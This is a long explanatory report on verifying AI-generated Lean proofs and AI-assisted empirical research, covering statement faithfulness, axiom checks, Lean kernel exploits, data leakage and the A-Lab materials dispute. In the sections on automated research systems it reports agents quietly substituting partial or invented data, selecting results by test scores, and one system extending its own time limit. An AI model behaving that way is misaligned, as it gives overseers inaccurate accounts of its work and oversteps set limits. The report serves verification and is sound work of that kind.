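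A formal statement is quick to read when it uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Reading takes much longer when Mathlib lacks definitions the statement needs. According to the Xena Project, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. At 100 lines an hour, reading the definitions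 would take 56 hours, and reading all the imported code would take more than 2,500. As of November 2026, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

The author considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would often leave a real group off the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove. But this argument doesn't apply to a definition so loose that it covers groups it shouldn't, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. A reader with limited time should therefore start by checking the definitions that would help the prover most if they were too loose.

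A bad definition in a shared library also affects every later theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that doing it poorly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

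### Which of the paper's claims does the code cover?

Correct Lean code can also prove less than the paper claims. OpenAI's release included 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13 percent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the Xena Project calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

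OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, and the post's author suspects OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. These 38 cases are therefore not exploits. They would mislead only a reader who assumed that a paper with Lean code has a machine-checked main result. The other papers have no such check, and three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error.

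A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture implies that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, which determines which functions on the space are smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers' broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist, need separate checking.

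Authors can make this much easier for readers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches statements in the paper with the Lean theorems that prove them and notes whether each is "as stated". It also explains the differences. One formal definition requires every point in a graph to have at least 7 connections, while the paper requires 5. This does not affect the results, because every point in the paper's random graphs has more than 7. One part of a lemma has no formal version because the Lean proof does not use it.

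### Does the code compile?

The code compiles only if Lean processes every file and finds no errors, which can require a powerful computer. The Xena Project's post describes examining Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The author's own machine soon ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Until then, the author declined to make any claims about the proof. The first attempt took place in a sandbox, a sensible precaution because AI-generated code could in theory delete a reader's files.

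Code that once compiled may also fail under a later version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland of its 26 Lean files, found that two no longer compiled under the current release. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for checking the files named a particular version of Lean. Authors can avoid this problem by recording the exact versions of Lean and its libraries.

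The same audit found 13 statements on the site that were stronger than what the files proved, although every file passed six checkers after the two repairs. The count is rough because AI agents did most of the reading, but it again suggests that descriptions of proofs are wrong more often than the proofs themselves.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

A Lean file can compile without proving its main theorem. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof. It produces a warning, but the rest of the file still compiles. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom can even be the theorem itself.

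The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem's proof depends on, directly or through other results. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. An unfinished step, for example, appears as `sorryAx`.

*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how one extra axiom can undermine a Lean proof. Lean can evaluate some expressions by running compiled code, which is faster than working through their definitions, but the proof then also assumes that the compiler is right. Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, found a function for which the two methods gave different results. When asked for one byte of a string at an enormous position, the function should return an empty string according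 to its definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

A proof could therefore show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Ilunga could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed blue checkmarks, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name, showing that the proof relied on compiled code. The core had no bug in this case. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

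The list of axioms can change even when the theorem does not. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem that used two axioms under one release of Lean and three under the next, because the newer release generated a different proof of a fact the theorem needed. The third axiom was `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's standard axioms, so the result was just as sound. A team should also check which axioms the particular theorem uses, because `lake check` reports those used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's built-in files, and can therefore list axioms that the theorem does not need.

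Lean code can define its own notation and commands, so a hostile file could make both the theorem and its list of axioms look better than they are. The tool Comparator addresses this by separating the statement from the proof. According to its entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a team supplies a challenge file, a solution file and a list of permitted axioms. The challenge file contains the statement, which the team writes or checks itself. Comparator checks whether the solution proves that same statement using only the permitted axioms, and it can also run a second checker on the proof.

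Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, divides the work this way. People review each new problem before it is added, and Comparator then verifies any number of solutions automatically. Most problems use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of extra setup, so the reviewers have little to read. But Comparator cannot correct a flawed challenge. When Karazoupis used its online version to test the weakened Goldbach statement, Comparator accepted the proof.

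The pseudonymous author Sonny wrote seven small files for *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* to test which checks catch which tricks. All seven compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as prime.

| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
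| Added axiom or placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms and enforcing strict rules about them |
| Skipping the core's check | 1 | Only checking the compiled proof again |

The counts show that no single check catches all of these tricks. They don't measure how common each trick is, because Sonny chose the tricks as demonstrations. For proofs from outside sources, Ilunga recommends the official guidance in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

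### Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's core?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians expect this to be true. Kumar's proof had no unfinished steps, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026), who created Lean and is its chief architect, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

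The bug was in how the core handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of constructing it, and a nested one contains itself inside another type, as a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the core builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter played no part in the data, it dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the core never checked it. A proof could use an invalid expression there to derive `False`, a statement that should have no proof.

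Lean's normal input system would have caught the invalid expression. The disproof bypassed it by using metaprogramming, in which Lean code generates other code, to send the definition directly to the core. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprogramming. He argues that the core has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from, because an attacker could also alter the compiled files or the computer's memory.

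On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean developers submitted a fix within an hour and released corrected versions. They also added tests based on the exploit and changed the core to check that parameters in nested types behave as parameters.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's core had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof contained an expression that exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, but the false proof had been checked with an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.

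De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Paulson (2026) is more skeptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, arguing that an independent checker needs a complete record of the proof, which takes a lot of memory, and that the checker can fail too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's core had missed.

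The postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's core. He found several, and nanoda caught every one. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker had caught an error in a proof presented as real. But the results show that a second checker can stop false proofs that the core would accept, as long as the two programs don't share the bug. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped with the Collatz proof, because its treatment of inductive types was translated from the core's.

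Lean has since made such checks easier. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a proof with Lean's own core and four other checkers. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind that proof is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, and Lean's original core checked the proof.

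Con-leche could still give a wrong answer if the compiler that translates it into machine code has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both checkers give a wrong answer.

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura writes that the current method of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, such as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and another project of more than 50 million lines. Teams with projects this large may have to use fewer checkers until the tools improve.

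How much effort this fourth question deserves depends on how often AI models look for such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. This is only one expert's experience. By contrast, the code for 38 results in OpenAI's release does not state the main theorem. For most proofs, a team will learn more from reading the statement than from adding a sixth checker. An extra checker is easy to add, though, and makes sense for a spectacular result. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche.

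### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow with a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Scientific American described the breakdown as the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some points. It also reported that verification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

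The formal statement covers less than many people would expect from the announcement. Most people understand the Navier–Stokes problem as a question about a fluid with no outside force, which OpenAI's result does not answer. The official problem statement also allows solutions with a force, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the alternatives in that statement, (C) and (D). Alternative (C) concerns a fluid that fills all of space, and (D) concerns one whose motion is periodic in space. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

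*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argues that the code gives no assurance about the written proof in OpenAI's 166-page paper, because an AI system can change the argument while translating it into Lean.

Their simplest example is the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

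is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a "proof" based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while *p*(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

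Bastounis and colleagues explain that the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original. A repaired argument is a success if the aim is to prove the theorem, but Lean's acceptance is only a proxy for whether the written proof is correct, since Lean can accept a translation that repairs the proof's errors.

They found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which starts with a smooth function *F* on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and recovers a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the recovered function using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5, which makes its result weaker.

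A short calculation shows that the paper's version is nevertheless sound, given an earlier bound that it relies on. Both functions are sums of waves with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. By the earlier bound, recovering the other function multiplies each wave by at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|), and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)<sup>*m*</sup>. The result is

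(1 + |*k*|)<sup>*m*</sup> × (1 + |*k*|) × (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup> = (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−3</sup>.

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the terms shrink faster than (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−2</sup>, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five, which leaves a power of −4 and a larger margin. It still proves the main theorem with this weaker bound. So Lean did not check the paper's exact estimate, but the difference does not point to an error in either proof.

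The second difference is in an argument that two solutions must have the same velocity. Both versions need to bound the effect of a pressure difference. The paper's bound depends on the size of the velocity difference within a region, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, and the Lean proof uses a simpler case that is easy to derive. The AI may have changed the argument because it would otherwise have had to prove the published theorem formally.

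Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, though they do not claim it is wrong. Their conclusion is reasonable for anyone who wants to use the proof's intermediate results or learn from its methods. Someone who only needs the main theorem can rely on the formal statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found checking by hand very time-consuming. They also asked an AI model about each of the two passages, and it described the differences in just over three minutes. However, they had told the model which passages to look at and suggested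 that something was wrong, so this doesn't show that a model would find such differences unprompted.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It describes its code repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. That is accurate for the main theorems, but Bastounis and colleagues have shown that it is inaccurate for some intermediate results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise separates checking the Lean proof from checking that the formal statements match the paper. OpenAI could answer much of the objection with a table like the one in the Kaplansky paper, listing each lemma and how its formal version differs.

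### The objection to the Connes counterexample

Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem but question the written argument. A paper by Nielsen on PhilArchive, a philosophy archive, goes further and rejects the result itself. The paper concerns OpenAI's announcement on August 1, 2026, that its AI had disproved Connes' rigidity conjecture.

The conjecture is about infinite groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining them. Every group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. For example, the pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group when added without carrying, and a different group when added with carrying and any digit beyond the second is dropped. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00, and adding any other element to itself also gives 00. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies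 of 01 to reach 00. The two groups have the same algebra because, for a finite group in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, the algebra depends only on the number of elements.

Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that two different infinite groups cannot have the same algebra if both have two properties. One is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (ICC), and the other is a form of rigidity called property (T).

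Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's construction extends the idea of carrying digits. The construction combines one infinite group with either of two others. In the first, adding any element to itself gives zero, while the second has elements that reach zero only when four copies are added together. The infinite group contributes no such elements, so the two combined groups differ. Their algebras are the same because the construction changes the rule for addition but preserves everything the algebras depend on.

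In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematical social network Mathstodon, posted the abstract of Nielsen's paper. According to the abstract, the disproof is invalid and "the conjecture remains open". Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and finding two independent ways it fails, both of which the paper also formalizes in Lean without any `sorry`.

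There seems to have been no direct reply or withdrawal, but there is good reason to think the conjecture is false. Zhou independently found another counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's two groups have the same parts and differ only in how one part acts on the other, so they do not depend on OpenAI's carrying construction. Even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's groups, the conjecture would remain open only if Zhou's proof also failed.

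Zhou's result is not a complete machine-checked replacement. Lean checked only selected parts of the original argument, and the archive *Lean Pool* (2026) lists a conditional formalization, which assumes some facts without proving them. The two constructions also use the same general principle to show that the algebras match, so a mistake in it would affect both. The reference site MathWorld also treats OpenAI's groups as a counterexample, which shows acceptance of the result but is not a separate check.

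If OpenAI's formal statement and Nielsen's contradicted each other, Lean proofs of both would together yield `False`, which would mean a bug in Lean's core or a hidden axiom in one of the files. It is much more likely that the two files define something differently, so that Nielsen's objection applies to a different object or property from the one in OpenAI's theorem. A mathematician could check by loading both files into the same version of Lean and trying to derive a contradiction. If the attempt fails, the definition where it fails is the one to compare with the conjecture.

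## Checking empirical scientific claims

Evidence that a molecule will treat a disease or that a powder contains a new material comes from data, simulations and laboratory measurements. No program can certify these claims the way a proof checker can certify a theorem. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the data and the code, and to save laboratory work for the candidates that pass.

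### Leakage between training and test data

Researchers usually judge a machine-learning result on a test set, a part of the data they keep out of training. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process, for example because records from the same patient are in both. The test score then partly measures memorization. Prasad and colleagues deliberately planted such shortcuts, but in real data nobody knows in advance where they are. The usual precaution is to split the data by source, so that everything from one patient or one laboratory is either in the training set or in the test set.

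*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for leakage. These systems use language models to come up with an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. The researchers invented a task that the language models could not have seen before. It was to classify strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

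They then flipped a random 20 or 30 percent of the test labels without telling the systems. If a program's true accuracy is *a* and a share *x* of the labels is wrong, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*)*x*.

When a fraction *x* of the labels is flipped, even a perfect program should score only 1 − *x* on average, or 70 percent if 30 percent of the labels are wrong. A score well above that suggests the program had access to the flipped labels. Other teams can use the same test without knowing how a leak might happen.

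Neither system looked at the test data during training. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported a score of 71 percent, above the limit of 70, after using only part of the dataset. Luck can easily produce such a score on a small sample. A perfect program's score has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points on the full 10,000 test examples but 2 points on 500. In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own data to save time. The finished papers did not mention either change. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented datasets in five runs, and its papers did not always say so. Anyone checking such a result should confirm which data the code loaded and how many rows it used.

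### The strength of the baseline

Even without leakage, a result can look impressive only because it was compared with weak methods. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) examined programs that generate new molecules. For comparison, the researchers built AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom at a random place in a molecule from the training data.

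AddCarbon is useless for finding drugs, but it scored well on a standard benchmark, according to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper. It received 1.000 for validity, 0.999 for uniqueness and 1.000 for novelty, since the benchmark counted any molecule that was not an exact copy as new. It scored 0.871 on a measure of how closely the generated molecules resemble real ones. Four of the five serious generators did worse, and the best scored 0.913. Like Kali, the software-repair system that could only delete functionality, AddCarbon gives a team an easy way to find out how little a system must do to score well.

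The choice of benchmark matters too. Luo and colleagues offered their two systems 20 datasets with meaningless names, at five levels of difficulty, and asked them to pick four. The AI Scientist v2 made 18 percent of its choices from the easiest level when the list left out the best known score on each dataset, and 47 percent when the list included it. An easy dataset makes a high score likely, though it leaves less room to beat the existing record.

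Agent Laboratory had a different bias. In 82 percent of the runs in which it chose datasets, it picked the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. Random selection would do this once in 4,845 tries. A team can avoid both problems by choosing the datasets itself before the search starts, along with the strongest existing method as the baseline.

### How many analyses were tried

Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless treatments and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one treatment appears to work is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 percent, which is 5 percent divided by the number of tests, brings that chance below 5 percent. But this correction is possible only if the researcher reports all 20 tests.

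A definition of success can also obscure the number of tries. *ProtDBench* (2026) is a benchmark for designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. It generates eight amino-acid sequences for each designed protein backbone and counts the backbone as a success if at least one sequence passes a computer filter. If each sequence had an independent 10 percent chance of passing, 57 percent of backbones would succeed. The benchmark also reports the success rate per sequence, so readers can compare the two.

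Automated research systems run many experiments and choose which to report. Luo and colleagues tested how these systems choose. They took five research attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, then made a second version with the test ranking reversed. Attempts should be chosen using validation data, with the test set reserved for a final measurement, so a sound selection rule would pick the same attempt in both versions. The systems instead favored attempts with strong test results, even when the training and validation results were weak. Choosing this way inflates the reported test score, just as the top score in any large pool tends to be inflated.

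The researchers found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only flattering measures. But the systems often chose measures arbitrarily. The choice could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the options, and sometimes a system replaced the measure it had been told to use.

### Auditing the logs and code

Researchers rarely report how many experiments they discarded. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether research by automated systems contained methodological faults. Its accuracy was 51 percent when it saw only the paper and 74 percent when it also saw the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults it caught with the share of its reported faults that were real, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Logs helped most in detecting faults in the choice of datasets, measures and results, and code helped in detecting experiments that did not match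 their description.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code. This is sensible, although an auditor that is wrong about a quarter of the time can only flag suspicious runs for people to check, not clear a paper. Logs and code would also expose interference with the experiment itself, as when the original AI Scientist extended its own time limit in a run described by Dharna and colleagues. The tests used systems and language models from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but readers still need to know what any system's paper left out.

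### A second scoring model

In many searches the evaluator is a model trained on laboratory data. A drug-design program may propose thousands of molecules, and a classifier predicts which will act on a particular protein. The search can then find molecules that only this classifier rates highly.

Renz and colleagues devised a check for this that needs no new laboratory work. They took data on molecules that chemists had already tested against a protein and divided them at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They then trained three classifiers:

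- The search model learned from one half, and its score guided the search.
- The seed control learned from the same half, starting from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

The researchers tracked all three scores, but the search received only the search model's. If the molecules really are becoming more active, all three should rise.

| Search model | Seed control | Data control | Likely explanation |
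|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The molecules are improving, or all three models share a flaw |
| Rises | Rises | Lags | The search is exploiting quirks of the data in the first half |
| Rises | Lags | Lags | The search is exploiting quirks of that one model, and perhaps of its data too |

Renz and colleagues tried three search methods on three proteins and ran each combination ten times. The search model's score consistently rose further than both control scores. The gap was wider for the data control, whose score sometimes stalled or fell while the search model's kept rising. Many of the top molecules also contained unstable groups or chains of atoms that chemists could not realistically make. The researchers advise ending a search when the control scores stop rising.

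Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gaps but questioned the explanation. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. Before training, they set aside a tenth of the molecules. They added close chemical variants of these and scored them all.

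The models already scored these molecules differently, although no search had produced them. For the protein EGFR, even the molecules that scored highest on the search model, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. The dataset had only 40 molecules active against EGFR, so each model was trained on fewer than 20 of them.

A team therefore can't interpret a gap until it knows how large the gap is for ordinary molecules with the same search-model score. If those molecules average 0.2 on the data control, a new molecule that also scores 0.2 doesn't indicate extra exploitation, but a batch that averages 0.05 would. By this standard, the gaps Renz and colleagues found were no larger than expected. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap nearly disappeared during the search. But they also changed the starting molecules,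 so the agreement between classifiers may not fully explain the smaller gap.

This objection matters more for explaining why the scores differ than for deciding whether to pursue a molecule. A molecule that scores 0.6 on one model and 0.2 on an equally good one is a weak drug candidate, whether the search exploited a good classifier or simply followed a poor one. Agreement between the models isn't enough either, since on the tasks where the scores rose together, one search method still produced molecules with repeated rings and sulfur chains that look nothing like drugs. The check also leaves less data for the search model, because some must be reserved for the control.

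Later work uses the same idea with different kinds of models. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) rescored its molecule generators with several property predictors and found that its main conclusion did not depend on any one of them.

*Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to the protein PD-L1. The structure predictor ESMFold2 guided the search, which could build on six frameworks. The search used 53 percent of its budget on a framework that scored well under ESMFold2. A second predictor, based on AlphaFold 2, placed the nanobodies differently against PD-L1, and none of the designs from that framework passed its test.

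Another version of the search used the second predictor between rounds to drop weak frameworks. This reduced the waste, but the final designs then needed some other check.

Two models can also share a flaw. Docking programs simulate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and they tend to give good scores to greasy molecules, which stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) demonstrated this by optimizing only a docking score, and the best-scoring molecules were greasy. A second docking program with the same bias would also have given them good scores.

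### Tests in the laboratory

A laboratory measurement does not depend on the predictor that chose the candidate. Since a team can usually test only a few candidates, it should first find out which computer scores have predicted past laboratory results. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) did this before choosing 90 of 1,000 designed backbones to test as binders for the protein GM2A. It warns that a structure predictor can be highly confident about a set of designs even when none bind.

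To choose a better criterion, the project compared possible criteria on designs with known laboratory results. It rated each criterion by multiplying two numbers, one for how well the criterion identified true binders and one for how well it rejected the rest. On the binder measure, 0 meant no better than random ranking and 1 meant perfect. Multiplying penalizes a criterion that does well on only one measure, since ratings of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.08, while two ratings of 0.5 give 0.25. The best criterion was the predictor's expected error where the two proteins meet, adjusted for the target.

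Some computer-designed proteins have passed laboratory tests. *SeedProteo* (2025) introduced a protein-design model, and a February 2026 revision added experiments on PD-L1 and the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells. Using surface plasmon resonance, which detects molecules as they attach to a coated surface, the team confirmed that a high proportion of the tested designs bound their targets. Some had picomolar affinity, meaning that they bind their targets even at extremely low concentrations.

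These measurements are much stronger evidence of binding than agreement among predictors is. They do not show that the proteins would block an infection or treat a cancer. Showing that would require tests in cells, animals and eventually people.

A hit rate also depends on how the team selected the designs it tested. If a team generated 1,000 designs, selected 90 to test, and found that 30 bound their target, the hit rate would be 33 percent, but this would not mean that a third of all 1,000 designs worked. A report should give both the number of designs generated and the number tested.

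The most demanding check is replication by another laboratory, working from the published description with its own materials. It can expose contamination, faulty equipment or a mistake in the analysis that the original team would repeat. If a full replication is too expensive, other researchers can test the principle behind a result, as physicists did with Krenn's entangled photons, or reanalyze the original measurements.

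### The A-Lab's 41 materials

In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and made 41 of them (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). The targets came from a database of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction.

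A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the peaks in the resulting pattern can be used to identify it. Software compared each sample's pattern with the one expected for the target and recorded a success if the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample. Otherwise the A-Lab tried another recipe, until it succeeded or ran out of options.

It tried 353 recipes, about six per target, which gave the software repeated chances to mistake a failure for a success.

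Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticized the analysis on social media, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to examine every claimed material. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they report problems with 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to make:

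| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the material was already known | 3 |

Some materials had more than one problem. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

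The most common problem concerned disorder. In the database's predicted structure for Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regular positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak, and its pattern matched a long-known family of mixtures in which magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random.

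The spacing of the atoms supports this explanation. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. In mixtures of this kind the width changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so the share of nickel should be

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

This is close to the one nickel atom in four that the recipe supplied. The sample had the right composition but lacked the arrangement that would have made it new.

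Five other targets were compounds of lead and antimony related to the pigment Naples yellow. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so X-rays could hardly have distinguished the predicted ordered compound from the known disordered one, whose pattern is nearly identical. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out the known ones, and that a good match with the prediction isn't enough.

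Ceder had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on January 19, 2026, Szymanski and colleagues write that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had leaked into the training data. They reanalyzed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

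These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, and the two teams also define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues ask for evidence of the ordering that would distinguish it from a known material. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not present their own fits as definitive. Szymanski and colleagues had the original data, but they were defending their own work.

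The corrected paper supports the claim that a robotic laboratory can make many compounds without being given recipes for them. It no longer supports the claim of 41 discoveries, and it acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review published almost two years after the critique and nine days before the correction, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

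The two groups now largely agree on how to check such a result. For the correction, Szymanski and colleagues tested whether any known material could explain each pattern as well as the target did, as their critics had asked. An automated laboratory could make this comparison before recording a success, and refer the sample to a person when X-ray data are not enough to distinguish the possibilities.

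## Organizing expert review and checking that the result is new

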